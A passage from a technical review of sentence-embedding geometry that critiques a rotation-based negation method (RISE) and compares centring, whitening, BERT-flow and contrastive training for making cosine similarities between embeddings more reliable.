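where ξ₁ and n₁ are the first coordinates. If the first coordinate is an ordinary one, ξ₁ is typically 1/√768 of the norm of ξ, so the alignment changes the tangent vector by only about 5% in 768 dimensions and 3% in 3,072. The rotation they describe as an alternative has a similarly small effect. RISE then amounts to adding nearly the same tangent vector to every sentence and staying on the sphere. Freenor and Alvarez note themselves that, for small angles, the averaging step is equivalent to averaging points and normalising afterwards. So the experiments don't separate "negation is a rotation" from "negation is a shift, seen after normalisation",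 and the gap of almost six percentage points over the mean difference vector probably has another cause.

They also prove that two RISE changes give nearly the same result in either order, and take this as strong evidence that changes in meaning behave like vector addition. The proof uses only the geometry of the sphere and the small size of the prototypes, so it would hold equally for two random prototypes of the same small size and is not evidence about language.

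Another argument for a universal rule is that the averaged changes for negation have cosines above 0.95 between languages. As described, though, those averages are taken over the aligned embeddings R(n)v, not the tangent vectors. Alignment puts every neutral sentence at e₁, so every changed sentence has a component of cos θ along e₁, and the averages for all languages share this component. If cos θ is 0.8 and the average of the tangent parts has norm 0.3, two languages with orthogonal average tangent parts would still get a cosine of 0.88.

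### The norms and the cone of multilingual BERT

RISE needs unit vectors because its logarithmic map takes the arccosine of a dot product. Freenor and Alvarez state that all three encoders produce vectors of constant norm. This is unlikely for multilingual BERT, because its final LayerNorm acts on single tokens and the norms of averaged BERT vectors varied in Klubička and Kelleher's datasets. The experiment must therefore have included a normalisation step. After normalisation, a constant shift in the raw vectors would appear as a larger rotation for a sentence with a small norm than for one with a large norm. Freenor and Alvarez don't check whether this effect contributes to the less consistent results for multilingual BERT.

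Multilingual BERT's embeddings also clearly lie in a cone, so even a prediction that ignores the sentence scores well. If we always predict the normalised mean of the target embeddings, the average cosine with the targets is ‖m‖, the norm of the mean unit vector, which is about the square root of the random-pair cosine. Hämmerl and colleagues found random-pair cosines of 0.49 in English and 0.56 in Spanish for this model, so a constant prediction would score about 0.70 and 0.75. RISE scored 0.709 with this model on the generated sentences and 0.736 on SICK. The comparison is only approximate because the texts differ and Freenor and Alvarez don't say how they pooled the token vectors.

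## Do centring, whitening and contrastive training make comparisons more reliable?

Sentence embeddings can share a common mean that makes unrelated sentences look alike. Centring estimates this mean and subtracts it, whitening also evens out the variance around it, and contrastive training changes the network itself. Centring and whitening became popular because they produced large gains on BERT, which was not trained to compare sentences. On more recent encoders, centring helps a little and full whitening usually makes comparisons worse.

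### Removing the mean and the top directions

Mu and Viswanath proposed their method, all-but-the-top, for static word vectors in 2017. It has three steps.

1. Compute the mean μ of all word vectors and subtract it from each: ṽ = v − μ.
2. Run principal component analysis on the centred vectors to find the directions u₁, u₂, … with the most variance.
3. Remove the first D of them: v′ = ṽ − (u₁·ṽ)u₁ − … − (u_D·ṽ)u_D.

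They suggest setting D, the number of top directions removed, to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, so three for vectors of 300. Data compression usually drops the smallest directions, but the top two directions in these vectors largely reflected how common a word is. The method improved 13 of 14 word-similarity scores for word2vec and GloVe, with an average gain of 1.7 points over all 14. It also improved sentence similarity by 4% on average over 21 datasets, with each sentence represented by the average of its word vectors.

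The published formula has a small error in step 3, where it uses the original v instead of the ṽ shown in the list above. As a result, all processed vectors have the same component, −uᵢ·μ, along each removed direction uᵢ, where the component should be zero. The vectors therefore still share a small nonzero mean unless μ is perpendicular to all of those directions. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which applied the method to vectors from Transformers, repeats the formula.

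### The order of centring and normalising

The angles also depend on whether we centre or normalise first. Suppose a collection contains the vectors a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (9, 0), whose mean is (6, 4). Centring first gives (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, −4), and then normalising does not change the angles between them. Normalising first gives (0.6, 0.8) for both a and b, and (1, 0) for c. Subtracting the new mean, (0.73, 0.53), leaves a and b identical and c pointing the opposite way.

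| Pair | Original angle | Centre, then normalise | Normalise, then centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0° | 90° | 0° |
| a and c | 53° | 127° | 180° |
| b and c | 53° | 143° | 180° |

Normalising before centring discards the norms, while centring before normalising turns differences in norm into differences in angle. The better order depends on the purpose. If the norms contain only noise, centring first adds that noise to the angles.

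Under the token model, it is better to centre mean-pooled embeddings before normalising them. Subtracting μ from the raw vectors leaves only the sentence part and the averaged variation, so two unrelated texts have an expected cosine of 0 at any length. After normalisation, a text of n tokens has a component of 1/√(1 + κ/n) along μ, and subtracting one fixed vector can't remove a component that varies with length. If κ = 10 and a collection has equal numbers of 5-token and 50-token texts, the average component is 0.75. Centring then leaves the short texts with a component of −0.17 along μ and the long ones with +0.17, so two unrelated 50-token texts have an expected cosine of 0.14. For the DeBERTa vectors of Liu and Shu, the same calculation gives a cosine of only about 0.02, so the order of the steps explains little of the length dependence they found after centring.

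The encoder often determines the order. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, checked 29 encoders, found that 28 already return vectors of norm 1, and compared two corrections for such vectors. Here μ̂ is μ divided by its norm.

- Subtraction: e′ = e − μ, followed by L2 normalisation.
- Projection: e′ = e − (e·μ̂)μ̂, followed by L2 normalisation.

Projection sets the component along μ to zero for every text, so it also removes the leftover that depends on length. However, it loses any useful information in that direction. On search tasks, projection had the better result in 35 of 38 models.

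Ren and colleagues attribute this advantage to errors in the estimate of μ, since projection cancels the part of the error that lies along μ. But they estimated μ from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the sampling error has a norm of at most about 0.003. A more likely cause is that the texts in the tasks differ from Wikipedia sentences in length and subject, so their embeddings have a different true mean.

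The mean embedding also depends on the prompt, the short instruction that many encoders expect before the text. For one E5 model, adding an instruction to classify the text rotated the mean by about 30°, while switching from English alone to a mixture of ten languages rotated it by 13°.

### Normalising flows and whitening

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, argued that BERT's sentence vectors contain enough meaning but arrange it badly. Their method, BERT-flow, trains a second network that turns the cloud of embeddings into a standard Gaussian, which is isotropic. The network f is invertible and maps a Gaussian vector z to an embedding u. Training maximises the likelihood of the embeddings,

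log p(u) = log p_Z(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(u)/∂u|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density. The density term is high when the transformed embeddings lie where the Gaussian is dense. The determinant term prevents a trivial solution in which f⁻¹ squeezes all embeddings into one point. Each layer of f splits the vector into two parts and adds a function of one part to the other, which a simple subtraction can undo. BERT's own weights stay fixed, and training needs no labels.

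Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, got similar gains from a single matrix. They write each embedding x as a row vector and transform it by

x̃ = (x − μ)W.

The matrix W has to give the transformed embeddings a covariance equal to the identity matrix I. The original covariance is

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ(xᵢ − μ),

and the transformation changes it to WᵀΣW. Since Σ is symmetric, it can be written as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances. Then W = UΛ^(−1/2) is a solution:

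WᵀΣW = Λ^(−1/2) UᵀUΛUᵀU Λ^(−1/2) = I.

Whitening rotates the centred embeddings onto their principal directions and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. Multiplying the whitening matrix W by any orthogonal matrix gives another whitening matrix that produces the same cosines, so the various forms of whitening differ only by a rotation.

Whitening enlarges the directions with the least variance most. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, whitening multiplies it by 100 relative to the other, whether it contains meaning or noise. Su and colleagues also offer a version that keeps only the first k columns of W, which drops the lowest-variance directions.

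Both methods became known for their results on the seven sentence-similarity datasets that Reimers and Gurevych used. The table gives averages over all seven datasets, calculated from the scores that Su and colleagues list. Sentence-BERT is the model that Reimers and Gurevych trained on sentence pairs.

| Post-processing | BERT | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 75.0 |
| Flow | 69.6 | 77.4 |
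| Whitening, all 768 coordinates | 69.2 | 76.6 |
| Whitening, 256 coordinates | 69.9 | 77.7 |

Full whitening added 5.5 points for BERT and 1.5 for a model already trained to compare sentences. The setting was also favourable, because the researchers fitted the flow and the matrix W to the test datasets' own sentences, without the labels. When they fitted them to sentences from other datasets, BERT scored 65.4 with flow and 67.6 with full whitening. Full whitening lowered BERT's score on one of the seven datasets, SICK, from 63.8 to 60.6.

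Simpler corrections gave much of the flow's gain. In Li and colleagues' tests on the STS-B dataset, BERT's last layer scored 47.3. Standardising each coordinate raised this to 55.5, removing the ten largest directions raised it to 60.4, and the flow raised it to 65.6. They also found that BERT's cosine similarity followed spelling too closely. Its correlation with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, was −0.50, compared with −0.25 for human ratings and −0.28 for the flow.

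High scores on these datasets can come largely from word overlap, so they don't prove that post-processing uncovers hidden meaning. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) applied better averaging and post-processing to several models, including one that gives every token a random vector. On sentence similarity, the random vectors scored close to BERT's. Random vectors can match two sentences only through the tokens the sentences share.

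### What contrastive training changes

Contrastive training works on the encoder itself. The encoder embeds a batch of N matching pairs, eᵢ and eᵢ⁺. With sᵢⱼ for the cosine between eᵢ and eⱼ⁺, the loss for pair i is

ℓᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)] = −sᵢᵢ/τ + log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ is a small positive number. The term −sᵢᵢ/τ falls as the two matching texts move together, and the sum falls as eᵢ moves away from the other texts in the batch. Wang and Isola (2020) called these two properties alignment and uniformity, and showed that the loss favours both when batches are large. SimCSE (2021) applied the method to sentences. Its supervised version matches each sentence with one that follows from it, and adds a sentence that contradicts it as an extra text to push away.

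The loss does not directly penalise a high random-pair cosine, because adding the same constant to every sᵢⱼ leaves it unchanged. A high baseline matters only because a cosine can't exceed 1, which limits how far matches can stand out. Suppose the batch has 128 pairs, each match has a cosine of 1 and all other pairs have 0.9. At τ = 0.05, the value *REZE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used to adapt encoders to specialised fields, the loss is 2.9, compared with 4.9 for random guessing, so training keeps pushing unrelated texts apart. At τ = 0.01 the loss is already 0.006, so the embeddings can stay in a narrow cone. A low temperature may be why E5-large kept a random-pair cosine of 0.696 after contrastive training.

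Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed (2022), in *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning*, ran 1,359 sentences through all-mpnet-base-v2, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the language models they were built from, and compared the token vectors. After contrastive training, the average cosine between random tokens was close to zero in the last layer, though it fell less in the middle layers. The dominant coordinates also disappeared. In the original MPNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 55% of the cosine between uses of the same word. In the trained model, the largest coordinate supplied 0.5%, and the top 209 coordinates together supplied half.

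The biggest change was within sentences. In the last layer of all-mpnet-base-v2, the average cosine between a token and the mean of its sentence was 0.834 above the baseline. Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed interpret this to mean that tokens in the same sentence are 83.4% similar to one another, which is too high because the mean includes the token itself. In a sentence of 12 tokens, the cosine between two different tokens would be about 0.7. In the token model, training weakens μ and strengthens the sentence part s, which makes the embedding depend less on length.

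A language model can produce good similarity scores without contrastive training. *SemPA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Llama 2 7B on the same seven datasets. Mean pooling scored 46.7, and LLM2Vec, which adds contrastive training and lets attention run in both directions, scored 75.9. A method with no training reached 70.0 by asking the model to sum up the sentence in one word and using the last token's vector. Mean pooling therefore scores poorly partly because it uses the wrong vectors, which no correction for anisotropy would fix.

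### Does the cone harm tasks at all?

A cone can raise every cosine without changing which texts are most alike. Suppose every normalised embedding makes the same angle θ with the common direction μ̂. Each embedding is then cos θ μ̂ + sin θ r, where r is a unit vector perpendicular to μ̂, and two embeddings have a cosine of

cos²θ + sin²θ (r·r′).

The cosine increases with r·r′, so the cone narrows the range of cosines but keeps their order. If cos²θ is 0.9, values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for r·r′ become cosines of 0.9, 0.95 and 1. A search system would return the same documents with or without the cone. Removing μ changes the order only if texts differ in their angle to μ, for instance because they differ in length.

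Clustering experiments are consistent with this. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) clustered BERT and RoBERTa embeddings of documents from five collections with known categories. They compared the original vectors with three versions reduced to ten dimensions using principal components, whitened principal components, or UMAP, a method that preserves each point's nearest neighbours. They clustered each version with k-means, which uses Euclidean distance, and with a variant that uses cosine.

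Whitening gave by far the most isotropic vectors, and they clustered better than the originals. UMAP usually made the vectors less isotropic but gave even better clusters. In one example, one transformation raised the isotropy score from 0.5 to 0.88 and the clustering score from 0.20 to 0.58, while another lowered isotropy to 0.13 and raised the clustering score to 0.73. Over 80 combinations of model, layer choice, collection and transformation, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality lay between −0.15 and 0.07.

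Those correlations are weaker evidence than the UMAP result, which shows directly that good clusters don't require isotropy. The correlations pool easy and hard collections, so a relation within each collection could disappear in the pooled data. Euclidean k-means is also unaffected by any offset shared by all points, such as a common mean.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, asked a similar question about text prediction. They trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, and varied the batch size, learning rate and other settings. Their main measure was the effective rank of the matrix of output vectors, which is another count of how many directions a cloud really uses. With pₖ for the share of the k-th singular value in the total, it is

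exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ).

Models with a higher effective rank generally predicted text better, but there were many exceptions in both directions. The training settings explain much of this. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, but they improved prediction only up to a point and then made it worse. Earlier work had attributed the deterioration of small Pythia models late in training to low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model based on OLMo, another open family of language models, with the configuration of a 14-million-parameter Pythia. It didn't deteriorate, and neither did a version trained with much smaller batches, which had a far lower rank. Cosine similarity and the geometry of the final token vectors predicted performance no better than effective rank did. These experiments didn't test sentence comparison, but they are the most controlled evidence that a model can perform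 well even when its geometry looks bad.

### Whitening on recent encoders

Ren and colleagues ran the widest recent test of these corrections. They scored five encoders on several hundred tasks from MMTEB, a multilingual benchmark for text embeddings, and estimated every correction from the same Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the change in the average score, in percentage points. The squared norm of the mean embedding is approximately the average cosine similarity between random pairs, which is about 0.72 for the first model and 0.04 for the last.

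| Encoder | Norm of the mean | Subtraction | Projection | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| Nomic-embed-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Removing a random direction instead changed almost nothing. All-but-the-top with one direction came within 0.18 points of projection for every encoder, even though for three of them the direction it removed was nearly perpendicular to μ. Both methods remove μ, so that is probably what helps.

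In a larger test, Ren and colleagues applied projection to 38 encoders. It reliably improved classification in 29 and reliably worsened it in none, where "reliably" means that the average change over tasks was more than twice its standard error. The improvement was more reliable in encoders with a larger mean (correlation 0.72). But they had added encoders with large means after noticing this pattern, so we can't infer from the 29 out of 38 how often projection would help a randomly chosen encoder. On search tasks, projection made four encoders reliably worse, and much of the average gain came from a single family, Snowflake's.

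Subtracting the mean without normalising again had hardly any effect, between −0.14 and +0.07 points. Normalising again can't matter for tasks scored by cosine, because cosine already divides out the norms. The difference between centring with and without this step must therefore come from tasks scored in other ways, such as those that train a classifier on the embeddings. A linear classifier can make up for a shift by changing its constant term, so centring alone doesn't help it. Normalising afterwards changes its input by putting all texts at the same distance from the mean.

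Lee and colleagues tested whitening on encoders that they had adapted to finance, chemistry or programming and then trained on individual tasks. These are the average scores before and after whitening, with 1,000 training examples per task.

| Encoder | Finance | Chemistry | Code search |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.706 → 0.569 | 0.675 → 0.395 | 0.357 → 0.363 |
| ModernBERT-embed | 0.819 → 0.660 | 0.687 → 0.375 | 0.516 → 0.507 |
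| GTE-large | 0.728 → 0.653 | 0.677 → 0.437 | 0.549 → 0.567 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.711 → 0.388 | 0.677 → 0.539 | 0.182 → 0.223 |

Lee and colleagues partly blame the small samples. They estimated the covariance from each task's training examples, and 1,000 vectors are too few to determine a covariance matrix of 768 or 1,024 dimensions well. With 100 examples, their smallest setting, most directions have no measured variance. The errors are worst in the directions with the least variance, which whitening enlarges most.

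Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because the code tasks used equally small ones and hardly suffered. All the code tasks were search tasks, while most of the finance and chemistry tasks were classification tasks. This fits the argument of Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh that evenly spread variance conflicts with well-separated clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) similarly concludes that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task and that recent encoders differ in how isotropic they are.

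Whitening can still help when a method needs uncorrelated coordinates. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) describes a search index that sorts documents into a tree. Whitening improved its results for three embedding models on two datasets, in one case by 24%. The researchers attribute the gain to whitening removing dependencies between coordinates, which their index needs to build good trees. The result is weak evidence that whitening would improve plain cosine search.

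### Uses that need the ranking and uses that need the number

Search, nearest-neighbour classification and the correlation scores in the tables above use only the order of similarities, but thresholds and comparisons of average similarity across collections depend on their values.

Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026), in *Correlation Is Not Enough*, describe a system that stores events from a person's life in a graph and considers a causal link between two events if their embeddings are close. They tested three language models pretrained on medical text and expected unrelated pairs to have cosines below 0.35. The average cosines were between 0.76 and 0.92, and no unrelated pair fell below 0.35 in any of the models.

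Their ten published example pairs show two problems behind this failure. For BioBERT, the eight related pairs have cosines of at least 0.814 and the two unrelated pairs at most 0.773. A threshold of 0.8 would have sorted all ten correctly, so the cone only made 0.35 the wrong cut-off. For the ELECTRA model, the unrelated pair of a breast-cancer gene and low mood scored 0.924, higher than five of the eight related pairs, so no threshold could sort all ten correctly.

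Contrastive training can change how pairs rank by cosine as well as the scale of the cosines. After a first round on 72,034 examples, the rank correlation of PubMedBERT's cosines with expert ratings rose from 0.633 to 0.828. A second round used pairs of concepts with no connection in a medical database as negatives. It widened the gap between related and unrelated pairs further but lowered the correlation by 4.5%. Biswas and colleagues did not try centring or a threshold chosen from random pairs, so it is unclear how much of the problem needed training.

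When using a similarity threshold, one can undo the compressed scale in the formula above by subtracting the random-pair cosine from each score and dividing the result by one minus the random-pair cosine, as the code-switching study in an earlier section did. The random pairs should resemble the texts in use, including in length.

Comparing average similarity across collections, such as whether one group's comments are more alike than another's, needs more care because centring can erase the difference being measured. Centring each group on its own mean brings the average cosine close to 0 in both, however uniform the comments are. Centring both on a shared mean makes the smaller group look more uniform just because it is smaller. If group A supplies 10% of the texts and group B 90%, and the difference between their means is δ, the shared mean lies 0.9‖δ‖ from A's mean and 0.1‖δ‖ from B's.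 The average dot product is then 0.81‖δ‖² within A but only 0.01‖δ‖² within B. The uncorrected average cosine between random pairs within each group is safer, since one minus its value is the average squared distance of the unit vectors from their mean, but the groups must still have matching text lengths.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies whitening to embedding association tests, which also depend on the cosine values themselves. These tests compare the average cosines between groups of words, for example to measure stereotypes. Whitening reduced the random-pair cosine of seven models to between 0.001 and 0.040. But the centring step guarantees a value near zero when the vectors spread evenly around their mean, so this result confirms that the procedure ran correctly but does not show that the tests measure stereotypes any better.

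Fitted transformations depend on the correction most of all. As the previous section showed, centring the original and the changed sentences separately deletes a pure shift. Centring both on one shared mean keeps it. Whitening also changes which maps count as rotations. Suppose a rotation R links the whitened embeddings of two sets of sentences, so that ỹ = x̃R. In the original coordinates, with the same μ and W for both sets, this becomes

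y − μ = (x − μ)WRW⁻¹.

The matrix WRW⁻¹ is generally not orthogonal, so a change of meaning that only rotates vectors in one set of coordinates can stretch or shrink them in the other, depending on their direction.
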